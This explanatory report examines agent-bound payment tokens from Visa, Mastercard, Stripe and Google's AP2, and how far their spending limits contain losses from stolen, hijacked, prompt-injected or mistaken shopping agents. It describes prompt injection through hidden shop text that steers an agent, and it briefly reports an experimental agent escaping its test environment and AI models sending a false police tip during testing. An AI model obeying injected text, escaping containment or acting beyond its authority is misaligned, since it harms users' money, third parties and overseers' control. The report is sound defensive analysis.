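# Agent-bound payment tokens: how far they limit losses from compromised, manipulated or mistaken AI agents

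## What is an agent-bound payment token, and what is it meant to contain?

An agent-bound payment token is a stand-in for a payment card number that only one identified AI agent may use. An AI agent here is a program built on a language model that searches shops, compares products and, if the user allows it, pays. The agent gets the token instead of the card number, and the token usually works only for certain merchants, up to a certain amount and for a certain time. Mastercard and Visa, the card networks, both introduced such tokens in 2025. The reasoning is that an agent with spending power will sometimes go wrong, and that the user then stands to lose less if the agent holds a narrow token rather than a card number. How much less depends on what went wrong and on how the payment system handles the token.

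### How an online card payment runs

Every card payment involves two banks. The customer's bank, the issuer, provides the card and approves or declines each payment. The merchant's bank, the acquirer, collects the money for the merchant. A card network connects the two banks. Other companies may also carry data between them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* (2024).

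When a customer presses the pay button, the merchant sends the card number, expiry date and amount to the acquirer, which passes the request through the network to the issuer. The issuer's approval or refusal comes back along the same path, normally within seconds. This exchange is called authorization. If the issuer approves, it has promised the money but not yet sent it. The merchant collects later, often when the goods ship, in a step called capture, and the banks then settle through the network. In the U.S. Treasury's *How CAS Works*, an outline of the service through which federal agencies accept cards, the money arrives the next day. Authorization is when the issuer can refuse the payment. After that, a customer who regrets the purchase has to ask for a cancellation or refund, or dispute the charge.

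An agent can also start a payment through this chain without any change to the chain, but the issuer can infer less from the request. In an ordinary web purchase, the person who enters the card number has also looked at the product and the price. EMVCo, the technical body that maintains the card industry's shared specifications, describes agents as new participants that can start a payment without the consumer's direct involvement. The issuer still receives a merchant, an amount and a credential, but it can no longer assume that a person looked at this purchase and wanted it. PYMNTS writes in *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* that an issuer may learn from a valid credential that an agent can pay, but still not know whether it should make this particular purchase.

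### From card number to token

A cardholder gives the same card number to every shop, and anyone who copies it can try it elsewhere. Tokenization, as EMVCo's *EMV® Payment Tokenisation* (2024) explains it, replaces the number with a different value that works only within set limits, such as on one device, at one merchant or for one kind of use. If a cardholder loses a phone with a token on it, the bank can delete that token and issue another to the new phone without replacing the card.

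The token takes the same route as a card number would, from the merchant through the acquirer and the network to the issuer, so merchants don't need to rebuild their checkouts. The merchant never sees the real card number. According to *How does PCI DSS apply to EMVCo Payment Tokens?* by the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets the security rules for card data, it is not feasible to recover the card number from a token, or even from a collection of tokens.

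A token is a number that someone could copy, so it is usually accompanied by a cryptogram, a short-lived code showing that its use for a payment is genuine. Someone who finds an old token in a shop's database would not have a fresh code to go with it. The council says a token needs a changing cryptogram "and/or" other controls that the payment system enforces during the transaction, so other controls can take the cryptogram's place.

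Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025), for companies that want to connect their agents to Visa's system, shows a sample response to a request for payment credentials. The response contains a sixteen-digit token number and an expiry date, both of which would fit into any checkout form, as well as a 28-character cryptogram and an identifier for whoever requested the token.

### What it means to bind a token to an agent

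An agent-bound payment token is tied to an AI agent, rather than to something such as a phone or a shop's system for stored cards, as ordinary payment tokens are. On its product page for Intelligent Commerce, its program for AI agents, Visa promises credentials that are "bound to that agent" and work only when the agent is buying on the user's behalf.

Registration and signatures bind the token to the agent. Under Visa's current onboarding rules, a company that wants its agent to pay this way must obtain an identifier as a token requestor, enter the agent in Visa's registry and pass certification before handling live cards. The agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key, and Visa checks the signature when the agent collects credentials. The user approves instructions with a passkey, a login credential tied to the user's device. The agent then requests credentials for a specific merchant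 and amount, and Visa provides a usable token before the merchant has asked for any money. The agent passes the credentials to the merchant by filling in the shop's guest checkout, as a human customer would, or through a direct software connection.

Visa assigns an agent identifier to the company behind the agent, as a single brand. Every running copy of that company's shopping assistant therefore shares the same identity, though each user's card gets its own token. Smaller companies can also work through an intermediary that holds one identifier for many agents and adds a code to each request to show which agent is making it. Visa can tell from a valid signature whose agent is requesting credentials, but not whether the copy serving a particular user is doing what that user wanted.

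A user can instead give an agent a card number by pasting it into the conversation. This requires no cooperation from a card network and works with any agent that can operate a web browser. The number is good at every merchant that takes the card, up to the card's credit limit, until it expires or the issuer blocks it. To the issuer, a purchase by the agent looks as if the cardholder had typed in the number. The number also stays in the text the agent works from, where instructions on a hostile web page might lead the agent to reveal it. It is perhaps in the provider's conversation logs as well, which would then fall under the card industry's security standard, since that applies wherever a company stores, processes or transmits card numbers. If the number leaks, the user needs a new card and has to update it at every shop that stored the old number, whereas if a token leaks, only that token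 has to be replaced.

### Black running shoes, size 10.5, at most $150

One sample customer request in Visa's guide asks for men's black running shoes in size 10.5, with good ratings only, and sets a purchase limit of $150. The request combines a price cap with several requirements unrelated to price, so it helps show which requirements a token can and cannot enforce on an agent.

In the guide's version of the purchase, the user enrolls a card, proves their identity to activate the token, types the request and authenticates it. The agent sends Visa a purchase instruction, which records what the user approved, and Visa returns a reference number for it. The agent shows the user a list of shoes, and the user picks a pair and then a card. The agent uses the reference number to collect the token, pays, and reports the outcome to Visa, which marks the purchase as complete.

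The $150 goes into a numeric field, and another field holds the time at which the instruction expires. "Black" and "size 10.5" have no dedicated fields, so they can be included only as free text. That matters little in this version, because the user looks at the shoes before the agent pays for them.

### Where the products stand in late 2026

Mastercard (2025) announced its Agent Pay program and Agentic Tokens on April 29, 2025, and Visa's guide dates from a pilot release that September. Newer products let the user skip reviewing each purchase. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that on September 17, 2026, Mastercard rolled out an option that gives an agent a virtual card and lets it buy online without checking in before each purchase, although the cardholder can cap spending, restrict retailers or require approval. Visa was still deploying Intelligent Commerce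 then. By late October it had nearly 50 AI partners live and expected to double that within months, according to *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026). On November 22 it announced a new version of its wallet for agents, Visa CLI, which *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) covered. Other companies still require the user's approval, as Meta does with its personal agent, Muse, which goes as far as the checkout and leaves the final decision to the user. Most shoppers seem to prefer giving approval themselves. In a survey of American and British fashion shoppers that Sataua cites, 7% would let an AI assistant buy without it under conditions set in advance. Visa's chief executive told investors in October that agent purchases remain "very small" beside the rest of the business, and research that Mastercard cited in July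 put them at 0.4% of online transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value. Mastercard's head of product, Jorn Lambert, nonetheless said in *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) that mass-market agents such as Muse had brought "a bit of a turning point". The networks are building these products before common standards are in place. EMVCo (2026) released a draft framework for such standards on September 1.

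### Four ways to go wrong

In the shoe purchase, a thief could steal the token by copying it on its way to the shop or finding it in a log, and then try to spend it. The agent has done nothing wrong and may keep working as usual. The thief has the token but not the agent's signing key, so they can't get another from the network.

A hijacked agent is worse. The attacker controls the agent's actions or its keys, perhaps after breaking into the provider's servers, and can make genuinely signed requests for new credentials in the agent's name.

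A manipulated agent runs as its makers built it, without any break-in, but misleading or hostile text steers it. Some of this is ordinary deception, such as invented reviews, which would fool a person as well. Prompt injection, which is specific to language models, means placing text in material the agent will read in order to change what the agent does. It works because the model takes in the user's request and the contents of a web page as one run of text, and cannot reliably tell instructions from material it was only supposed to read. Suppose a shoe shop adds a line in pale grey at the foot of its page, asking AI assistants to end their reply with "Happy running!" A user asks for a comparison of three pairs and gets it, followed by "Happy running!", which the user never asked for. This addition is harmless, but a shop could use the same method to steer the agent towards a particular pair.

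Finally, a mistaken agent buys the wrong thing with no attacker involved. It might read an American shoe size of 10.5 as a British size and order shoes that are too big. Umoh's *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* gives the example of a nonrefundable flight booked within budget but for the wrong date. Errors of judgment are common, as a shopping test by Visa (2026) suggests, in which 22 AI models failed 42.8% of their runs. A model could fail by not finding out enough about the customer, so this figure is not a rate of wrong purchases.

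These cases can overlap. A confusing product page may be sloppy or a trap, and the agent's error looks the same either way. A prompt injection that gets an agent to give up its keys turns a manipulated agent into a hijacked one. The distinctions still matter because binding helps with only one of the four cases, in which a thief presents a stolen token. Someone can then at least notice that the thief is not the agent the token belongs to. In the other three cases, the request comes from the right agent or from someone holding its keys, so an identity check passes. Any remaining protection has to come from the limits on what the token can buy.

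### Least privilege, and containment as opposed to prevention

Such limits apply the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included among their design principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle covers mistakes as well as attacks. Buying the shoes requires one payment of at most $150, to a shop that sells shoes, within the next few days. A card number lets the agent do far more than that, and only an attacker or a malfunctioning agent would use the extra power.

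Least privilege is a form of containment, which limits the harm when an agent fails. Prevention makes failure less likely, for example by training the model to disregard instructions in web pages, screening what it reads, or guarding its keys. A token does none of this, so an agent with a $150 token is as easy to manipulate as the same agent with a credit card.

Recent experience suggests that prevention is not reliable enough to make the other safeguards unnecessary. Umoh reports that an experimental OpenAI agent escaped its test environment in July 2026 and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and that Anthropic's Claude models sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Mastercard's chief technology officer, Ed McLaughlin, told Umoh that the key is to know which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy, and to bring in a human who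 can refuse "even if the agent goes rogue". This human check is additional to the token's limits, and the newer products let the cardholder leave it out.

Containment is attractive because it depends so little on the agent. A bank's computer can reject a $162 purchase against a $150 limit without reading any web pages, so text on a shop's website cannot override the limit. But the computer does not read the user's request either, so it will approve a $149 pair of shoes in the wrong size as readily as a pair in the right size. The wrong-size pair is a permitted but unwanted purchase, meaning one that satisfies every limit on the token but is not what the user asked for.

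## What limits can the token carry, and who enforces them?

Visa's program stores the $150 limit on the shoe purchase in the purchase instruction, a separate record that Visa holds, rather than in the token number itself. The limit restrains the agent only if Visa checks that record before releasing a usable credential or before passing a payment on to the issuer. Mastercard, Stripe and Google's Agent Payments Protocol record their limits elsewhere and rely on other companies to check them. For each limit, it therefore matters who records it and whose systems can refuse a payment that violates it.

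### From card enrollment to purchase instruction

In Visa's developer guide, the first step is enrollment, in which the agent's company submits the cardholder's phone number, country and email address, some data about the device, and a reference to the stored card. If the combination of device and card is new to Visa's passkey service, the issuer can approve it or ask the cardholder for verification, such as a one-time code sent by text message or a confirmation in the banking app.

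Enrollment gives the agent a token tied to that agent, but no permission to spend. It also sets no limits on purchases. It has no field for a merchant or an amount, though the optional consent records can include an end date.

Permission comes with the purchase instruction. The guide requires three facts about the purchase: a decline threshold, which is an amount and a currency; the time at which the instruction expires; and a description. It also requires evidence of how and when the user authenticated. The preferred merchant, the quantity and the user's original wording are optional. (Visa files the purchase fields under the heading "mandates". They are entries in Visa's own record, unlike the signed mandates of the Agent Payments Protocol, described below.)

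CyberSource, a payment company that Visa owns, publishes software for connecting to the same service. CyberSource's *Class* also lists two optional instruction fields, a merchant category and a category code. Card networks give every merchant a category code, such as 5311 for department stores and 5661 for shoe shops. The software treats an instruction as invalid if it lacks a threshold, an expiry time or a description. The developers have switched off the format checks on the description's text, so the software does not test what the description contains, and Visa's sample fills the field with the word "description".

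That sample also has a threshold of $10,000, an empty merchant field and the customer prompt "Authorize payment to Best Buy". These are placeholder values, not recommendations, but they show how a merchant the user named can end up in free text while the merchant field stays blank.

The user may not see all of these fields when approving them. *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*, a guide from Basis Theory, which stores card data for other businesses and connects them to Visa's program, says that the passkey prompt shows either the description or the merchant name, and that the agent's company has to supply one of the two. In its example, the user approves an instruction to "plan and book a trip to Europe", with a $500 limit and an expiry date. The guide also compares an instruction to telling an assistant "you can spend up to $500 on electronics, but only until Friday". The amount and the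 deadline have their own fields, but "electronics" would have to go into the description.

Integrations also differ in when the user approves. In Visa's developer guide, the user authenticates the request before seeing any products. On Visa's product page, the customer chooses a product first and then authenticates with a passkey. Juspay, a payment company that connects agents to Visa, uses the same order and then creates an instruction containing the transaction details. An instruction created after the choice can contain the shop and the exact price, while one created before the search has to leave room for whatever the agent finds. Limits within the same Visa service can therefore be tighter for one agent than for another.

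The agent can also change an instruction later, and Visa gives a new spending limit as an example. The guide requires the update to include evidence of authentication. CyberSource says the service may hold a change until the cardholder authenticates again. Neither company has published which changes trigger this, so a user who expects a $150 limit to stay fixed is relying on a rule they can't check.

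### Credential release

When the agent asks for payment credentials, the guide requires it to give the merchant's name, country and web address, the currency and the total. All of these details come from the agent, and the merchant has not yet taken part in the exchange. The products, their quantities and the delivery address are optional.

Visa's sample request lists ten red balloons at $100 each in an order totaling $100. The amounts are obviously placeholders, so the sample shows the names of the fields but not which ones Visa checks against each other.

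Basis Theory splits the information in the same way. Its instruction sets the $500 limit and the expiry date, while the merchant (Amazon) and the products (two widgets at $99.99) first appear in the request for credentials. The agent company's server sends that request using a private key, so the "agent" in these documents may be ordinary program code that passes on the language model's choices. This makes it harder for a hostile web page to get at the key, but the model still chooses the shop and the product.

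According to CyberSource, Visa's service either returns a signed package containing the encrypted credentials or holds the request until the cardholder authenticates again. CyberSource does not describe a separate outcome for a purchase that breaks the instruction, such as an error when the total is above the threshold.

The developer guide, last revised in December 2025, covers companies that connect through the Visa Acceptance Platform, whose web addresses are still labelled "v1". Companies that connect directly now use a second version. Under Visa's current instructions for them, which add the signature check, the agent's company encrypts the instruction before sending it, with room for up to 512,000 bytes. Visa's getting-started page for this version does not list the fields an instruction must contain. They probably still include a threshold, an expiry time and a description, since the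 product would make little sense without them, but the older guide is not proof of this.

### What Visa compares, and when

On its product page, Visa promises two checks. At credential release, the agent's request must match the instruction that the user authenticated. At authorization, the merchant's request must match what the agent asked for. The first check restrains the agent, and the second restrains the merchant and anyone who has stolen the credential.

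Suppose the agent finds a pair at $139. Visa compares $139 with the $150 threshold and releases the credential. If the shop then tries to charge $149, a system that checked the charge only against the user's threshold would allow it, but one that checked it against the agent's $139 request would refuse it. Using both checks is therefore stricter than using the user's threshold alone, provided Visa runs them as described.

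The documentation fits the promise fairly well for the amount at credential release. The guide makes the threshold compulsory, calls it a *decline* threshold, and says the instruction lets Visa verify that the agent is acting as the customer wanted. Visa has not published the exact rule, so it is unclear whether the threshold applies to each payment or to all payments under one instruction, which can repeat weekly. This affects how much a user can lose.

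It is harder to tell whether the merchant field is enforced. CyberSource describes it as the user's "preference", which sounds more like a wish than a prohibition. Public documents do not establish whether Visa refuses the request if the user prefers one shoe shop and the agent asks for credentials at another.

Limiting which item the agent buys is harder still. According to PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf*, Rubail Birwadker, a senior vice president at Visa, told a podcast in September 2025 that Visa matches the attempted purchase against the user's natural-language prompt and creates a cryptogram only if the two agree. This would be a much stronger limit than a price cap, since it could catch black shoes in the wrong size. But the software has to interpret phrases such as "good ratings only" to check them against a shopping basket, and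 Visa has not documented how it does this or how often it is right. The prompt and the product list are also both optional in the developer guide, so a valid request can omit the information needed for the comparison. Birwadker acknowledged that Visa was at a very early stage and did not know what kinds of fraud it would see.

The evidence for the check at authorization is mostly statements like this one. In PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, an interview at the program's launch in April 2025, Mark Nelsen, Visa's head of consumer products, said that Visa loads the instruction into VisaNet, its payment network, and sends the transaction to the issuer for approval "if everything matches". The limits he listed included dollar amounts, merchant categories and approval prompts. On this description, the network would stop a payment that didn't match the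 instruction before the issuer saw it, and the issuer would not need to know what the agent had been told to buy.

Visa can apply rules at that point, as it already offers companies controls for commercial cards that restrict spending, merchant category and hours when a payment comes up for authorization. To check a payment against the merchant the agent named, Visa also needs a way to tell that both records refer to the same business. The agent gives a shop's name and web address, while the authorization request carries the identifiers that the acquirer uses, which may belong to a parent company or a payment service. Visa states on its product page that such a mechanism "must be available", which seems to be a requirement not yet met, and describes the whole product as still in development.

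The public record supports the claim that the total is checked when the credential is released. For the check at authorization, it contains Visa's promise and its executives' descriptions, but no specification of which fields must match, how closely, or what happens when they don't.

The agent's closing report to Visa cannot stop a payment, but it helps with tracking and disputes. It repeats the merchant and the total, and may add approval codes, shipping and product details. The merchant's payment processor handles the authorization, so Basis Theory, whose software recorded the $500 limit, never sees the charge and has no function for looking up what happened to a credential after its release.

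### How long the cryptogram works

When the agent requests credentials, it can also ask for a validity window for the cryptogram. Visa's sample request uses 10,080 minutes (seven days). The field is optional, and the guide gives no default or maximum.

A credential that lasts a week may suit a shop that requests authorization only when it ships, or one that retries after a technical failure. An agent that pays within seconds of receiving the credential doesn't need that long. For the shoe purchase, 15 minutes would probably be enough, and the credential would have expired before a thief found it in a log the next morning.

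The instruction has its own expiry time, which can conflict with the cryptogram's. Suppose an instruction expires on Friday and a credential is released on Thursday with a cryptogram valid for seven days. Visa would refuse a payment on Saturday if it checked the instruction again during authorization, but if it checked only the cryptogram, the payment could go through until the following Thursday. Visa's guide doesn't specify which it checks. Basis Theory instead ties the life of the credential to the instruction. In its example, an instruction created on January 15, 2026 leads to a credential that expires on February 20, five weeks later. Basis Theory also describes the credential as single-use, which Visa's guide does not do for the credentials in its own examples.

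### Why the issuer sees a shop and a total

An authorization request is meant to help the card issuer decide whether to approve a payment, and its contents reflect that. *Authorization samples*, published by the payment processor Paymentology, shows a Visa request whose summary gives the time, the network, the type of spending, the merchant's name and address, and the amount. An issuer can use these details to check the available credit and look for signs of fraud without knowing which items the customer bought.

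The format also goes back to payment terminals in shops, which often received only the total the cashier keyed in, while the list of items stayed in the till. Online shops have the basket in digital form but no common catalogue, so a bank cannot interpret one shop's code for a black shoe in size 10.5. Many customers would also not want their bank to have an itemized record of their purchases.

Some business card payments include item-by-item data, but merchants normally send it only with the capture, which is too late to affect authorization. With American health spending account cards, approval can depend on the shop reporting how much of the total is for eligible products. Ordinary consumer purchases have neither arrangement.

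A merchant category code only partly fills the gap. Limiting the token to code 5661 would keep the agent from buying a television at an electronics shop, but also from buying running shoes at a department store or sports shop.

Visa could learn about the items from the optional product list in the credential request, but the agent supplies that list. An agent that has misread an American size as a British one will report in good faith that it is buying a size 10.5.

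### Mastercard's tokens at an ordinary checkout

An ordinary checkout form has a box for a three- or four-digit security code but none for a cryptogram. Mastercard's agentic tokens therefore use a *dynamic token verification code*, a short, changing code that the agent types into the security code box. The merchant's form accepts it like any other security code, and Mastercard can check it when the payment reaches its network. Basis Theory's credentials use the same format, with a number, an expiry date and a security code.

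This makes agentic tokens usable at shops that have not prepared for agents. But the shop cannot tell from the number and code it receives that the user wanted to spend at most $150, so a limit on the purchase still depends on what Mastercard, the issuer or the agent's company has on record.

### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard developed a more detailed record with Google and released it in March 2026 as an open specification called Verifiable Intent. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2026), describes it as a tamper-resistant record of who authorized the agent, what instructions that person gave, and what the agent and the merchant then did.

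In the specification, the record consists of layers of digital signatures. In the first layer, the issuer or another credential provider vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to the cardholder. The cardholder uses that key to sign the second layer. If they are present for the purchase, they sign the finished basket and the payment, and no third layer is needed. If the agent will shop alone, they sign a set of constraints and the agent's public key, and the agent later signs the purchase it has chosen in a third layer. A company that receives the record can check that the right agent signed and that the purchase satisfies the constraints.

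Each constraint has a defined type, so software can check it without interpreting a sentence. Payment constraints cover the amount, the permitted payees, a cumulative budget and the frequency of payments. Checkout constraints cover the permitted merchants and the line items, meaning acceptable products and their quantities. Another type ties the payment to its checkout, so that an agent cannot show the merchant one purchase and the network another.

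These types can express the shoe request more precisely than Visa's fields. The $150 is an amount ceiling, and the user's trusted shops form a payee allow-list. A black pair in size 10.5 can be a line item, if somebody has worked out beforehand which products qualify. There is still no type for "good ratings only", so the user would have to do much of the shopping before signing to produce a list of well-rated shoes.

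Fourez explains that Verifiable Intent uses a technique called selective disclosure to share only the minimum information each party needs. The merchant needs the basket and the network needs the payment, so the merchant has to check the line items against the signed constraints. This gets around the missing item data in card authorizations, but the merchant profits from the sale it is checking, and a careless or dishonest merchant can let the wrong item through. The signed constraints would remain as evidence in a dispute.

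For unattended purchases, Fourez says only that the record lets merchants judge whether to ask for further confirmation, which leaves the decision with them. Mastercard planned in March 2026 to build Verifiable Intent into the Agent Pay interfaces "in the coming months". The published specification documents what a limit can look like and how to verify it, but Fourez's announcement came too early to show whether a particular Agent Pay transaction goes through that verification.

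### Open and closed mandates in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, which Google introduced in September 2025, has a closely related structure, and Mastercard designed Verifiable Intent to fit it. A mandate in AP2 is a signed authorization. An open mandate states conditions, such as the permitted merchants, the amount ceiling and the items, and names the key of the agent that may act on it. The user signs it on a trusted surface, a screen outside the language model's control. A closed mandate approves one specific purchase, with its merchant, basket and total. (Google's first version had an Intent Mandate and a Cart Mandate for roughly these two roles.)

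For the shoes, the user could sign an open mandate for black running shoes in size 10.5 at no more than $150 and leave the agent to shop. When the agent found a pair at $139, it would sign a closed mandate for that pair and attach the open one. If the user wanted to see the shoes first, they would approve the closed mandate themselves and wouldn't need an open one.

AP2 also separates the checkout, which concerns the merchant, from the payment, which concerns the wallet, the network and the issuer. The merchant can check the basket, and the wallet or network can check the amount and the payee. The signature on a mandate proves that somebody agreed to its terms, but it doesn't trigger these checks or block a payment. The company that holds the user's card details has to compare the closed mandate with the open one and withhold the token if they conflict.

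That company must do more to enforce a cumulative budget than an amount ceiling. Suppose the user allows $150 in total and the agent makes three $60 purchases at different shops. Each purchase is within the budget, but together they come to $180. No shop can detect the overspend, because none knows about the other two purchases. Only a wallet or network that keeps a running total of all three payments can refuse the last one.

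### Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens

In Visa's program, the network gives a token to the agent, whereas Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, has the agent's company issue a Shared Payment Token to the seller. The company already has the customer's payment method in its Stripe account. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, documentation for a product in private preview, describes the token as a limited reference that never reveals the card number.

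According to that page, the agent restricts the token to one seller, sets an expiry time, and caps the amount at the transaction total. For a $139 pair of shoes, the seller would get a token for $139 and could not charge $150, even if the user had been willing to spend that much.

Stripe's technical reference, *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken*, is a little looser. It requires a currency and a maximum amount, but the expiry time is optional. The request must also contain a section on the seller, though both fields in it are optional. The example token permits $10 and expires 24 hours after creation. Stripe defines the maximum as the most that can be *captured* with the token, and the token's record includes the amount captured so far, so the maximum seems to cap the token's total spending. Stripe is in a good position to enforce this cap because the seller has to go back to Stripe to take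 the money.

These limits protect the customer from the seller and from anyone who steals the token, but much less from the agent. If the agent's company has lost control of its software, an attacker can issue a token to a different seller for a larger amount, and Stripe will enforce the attacker's limits instead of the user's. Neither document describes a record of the user's own limit that Stripe could check the new token against. The agent's company could keep such a record itself, in code that the language model cannot alter, but the protection would then come from that code rather than from the token.

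### The limits side by side

In the table, "the mandate systems" means Verifiable Intent and AP2. A "yes" in the last column means that the system either rejects a request that omits the limit or requires companies to supply the limit.

| Limit | Who sets it | Who checks it | When | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Visa, by registering the agent's company; in the mandate systems, the user names the agent's key | Visa, or whoever verifies the mandate | Credential release at Visa; before payment in the mandate systems | Yes in Visa's direct connection and for unattended purchases in the mandate systems |
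| Merchant | The user, as a preference or an allow-list; at Stripe, the agent | Visa, by its own account; Stripe; the merchant, wallet or network in the mandate systems | Credential release, and at authorization if Visa's matching works as described; at payment for Stripe | Optional in Visa's instruction, though the agent must name a merchant to get credentials; at Stripe the seller section is compulsory but its fields are optional |
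| Merchant category | The user, through an optional code | Visa, according to its executives | At authorization, by the same account | No |
| Amount | The user at Visa and in the mandate systems; the agent at Stripe | Visa; Stripe; the wallet or network | Credential release at Visa, and again at authorization by its account; capture at Stripe | Yes at Visa and Stripe; an optional constraint in the mandate systems |
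| Cumulative budget | The user, in an open mandate or its equivalent; at Stripe, the agent's maximum for one token | A wallet or network that keeps a running total; Stripe for its own tokens | Each payment | No separate field in Visa's guide; optional in the mandate systems |
| Time | The user approves the instruction's expiry; the agent's company can choose the cryptogram's window | Visa; Stripe; whoever verifies the mandate | Credential release, and at payment for the cryptogram and for Stripe's expiry | The instruction's expiry is compulsory at Visa; the cryptogram's window and Stripe's expiry are optional |
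| Item | The user, in free text at Visa or as line items in the mandate systems | The merchant in the mandate systems; at Visa, only executives' statements describe a check | Before payment | Visa requires a description, with no set content; line items are optional |

The entries for Visa assume that the customer pays with a Visa card, which is no longer certain. Visa has been piloting Intelligent Commerce Connect, a service that combines spending controls with support for other networks' cards, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Aims to Give Businesses Agentic Commerce On-Ramp*. If the customer used a Mastercard, for example, Visa's platform could still compare the agent's request with the user's instruction before releasing the credential. But the merchant's charge would travel over Mastercard's network, where VisaNet could not stop it. Mastercard or the issuer could check the charge again at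 authorization, but only if someone had passed them the limit.

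## How much money can be lost before the limits stop it?

If a token's limits work, its user can calculate the largest possible loss before the agent buys anything. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to make this possible. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. If hostile text leads an agent to choose a malicious product, companies still check the purchase against the user's constraints. These checks are supposed to ensure that the "worst-case financial and logical impacts are strictly bounded".

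The loss from a single payment is limited if the mandate sets a maximum amount and the company that releases the payment token checks it. The total loss is harder to limit because it also depends on how many payments the agent can make and on who keeps count.

### What AP2's bound depends on

AP2 allows a mandate to omit its constraints, which leaves nothing to check. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) examined the two sample shopping agents that come with version 0.2 of the protocol. One builds its mandates without constraints, and the tests in AP2's software kit confirm that an empty list produces no violations. They conclude that the limit on losses comes from whoever deploys the agent, not from the protocol. That seems right, although this sample handles purchases in which the user approves the finished cart and so can see the total. The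 sample for unattended purchases, where omitting constraints would be much more dangerous, does set an amount range and a list of payees.

An amount ceiling also doesn't limit how often the agent pays. In one example in AP2's documentation, an agent buys a $199 pair of sneakers under an open mandate that permits payments of up to $200 to one merchant and expires after an hour. The agent must not use the mandate again unless the first purchase has failed. AP2 suggests enforcing this with ordinary program code that checks each purchase before the agent's key signs it. Text on a web page can't change that code, but an attacker who has the key can bypass it. The wallet, the network and the merchant's payment processor may then reject the extra purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If none did, an attacker who signed one $199 purchase a minute could spend $11,940 within the hour.

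A mandate for repeated purchases can also set a total budget and a maximum number of payments. AP2's claim therefore also applies to the total loss if the mandate sets a budget and a company outside the attacker's control enforces it.

### The largest loss from one token

The formulas and worked figures below are original calculations, not numbers from AP2 or a card network. They count the full price of every payment the user did not want, before any refund.

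A single-use token with an amount ceiling *C* can lose at most *C*, which is $150 for the running shoes.

If a reusable token has a cumulative budget *B* and the agent has already spent *S*, at most *B* − *S* can still be lost. With a $300 budget, $300 is at risk at first, and $161 after the agent buys a pair of shoes for $139. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which deals with AI agents that delegate work to one another, uses the same subtraction to limit the damage from a compromised agent. *APEX* (2026), a system for agents that pay for access to online services, applies it to money by blocking any request that would take the day's spending over the daily budget.

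If a budget renews, it limits the loss only within each period. Stripe's *spending controls* include a default limit of $500 a day on new cards that businesses create through Stripe. Daily limits reset at midnight UTC, so an attacker could spend $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after.

Without a cumulative budget, the loss depends on how quickly the agent buys and for how long:

*largest loss ≈ C × purchases per hour × hours until the token stops working*

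The token works until it expires or somebody notices the problem and revokes it. The card's available credit caps the loss. The table uses a $150 ceiling for every token and assumes that companies enforce the limits shown.

| Credential | Calculation | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Single-use token | 1 × $150 | $150 |
| Reusable token with an unspent $300 budget | $300 − $0 | $300 |
| Reusable token without a budget, one purchase an hour, stopped after six hours | 6 × $150 | $900 |
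| The same token, valid for seven days and never stopped | 168 × $150 | $25,200, or $10,000 if that is the available credit |
| Raw card number with $10,000 of available credit | The whole credit line | $10,000 |

Over a full week, the token without a budget can allow as large a loss as the raw card number. The $150 ceiling only slows the loss. An attacker needs 67 purchases to use up $10,000 of credit, which takes just under three days at one purchase an hour, or just over an hour at one a minute. The issuer's fraud checks might stop either attack sooner, but they might also be less likely to flag 67 ordinary-looking purchases than a single charge for $10,000.

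An attacker can choose how often to buy. A mistaken agent will often buy the wrong thing once and stop, but software can also get stuck repeating an action. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases in which AI agents overran their budgets for the paid use of language models, and warns that a single retry loop can cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices. These charges were for running the agents, not for purchases the agents made, but an agent that kept retrying a purchase could do similar damage.

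Limiting the number of payments also limits losses. If a token allows twelve payments of up to $150, the most that can be lost is $1,800, even without a separate budget. Visa's network already has the technology for this, since its commercial card controls can cap both total spending and the number of authorizations in a given period. Visa's guide doesn't specify whether the decline threshold for AI agents applies to each payment or to all of them together. If it applies to each payment, a weekly payment instruction with a $150 threshold could lead to losses of $7,800 over a year instead of $150.

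### Why a budget needs one current counter

A cumulative budget works only if the company enforcing it knows about every payment. If two wallets keep separate counts for the same $300 budget, the agent can spend $300 through each, or $600 in total. Every company that can approve a payment therefore has to check and update the same counter.

Even a single counter can fail when payments arrive together. Suppose an agent with a $300 budget sends three $150 payments at the same moment. If the software checks all three before recording any of them, it compares each with a total of $0 and approves it, so the agent spends $450. An attacker who controls the timing could do this on purpose with many more payments.

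Khan reproduced the problem with three agents that shared a budget of 60 units for language model use. Each agent checked the budget, made a call that cost 23 units and only then recorded the cost. In each of 30 trials, they spent a total of 69 units. The trials were nearly identical, so they don't show how common the fault is. Khan then changed the software to handle one budget check at a time and reserve the estimated cost before each call. With this change, the agents didn't overspend in any of the 30 trials, but only one agent per trial got to make its call. The software had estimated 31 units per call, so a second reservation would have taken the total to 62, even though two calls would have cost only 46.

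Card issuers normally reserve the amount from the card's credit line as soon as they approve a payment. A token budget can also count payments at authorization, provided that it checks the limit and reserves the amount in one step. *APEX* calculates the day's spending from payments that have already settled or whose tokens have been used, so two requests that arrive together could both pass the check even if their total exceeds the limit, unless the software also makes one wait for the other.

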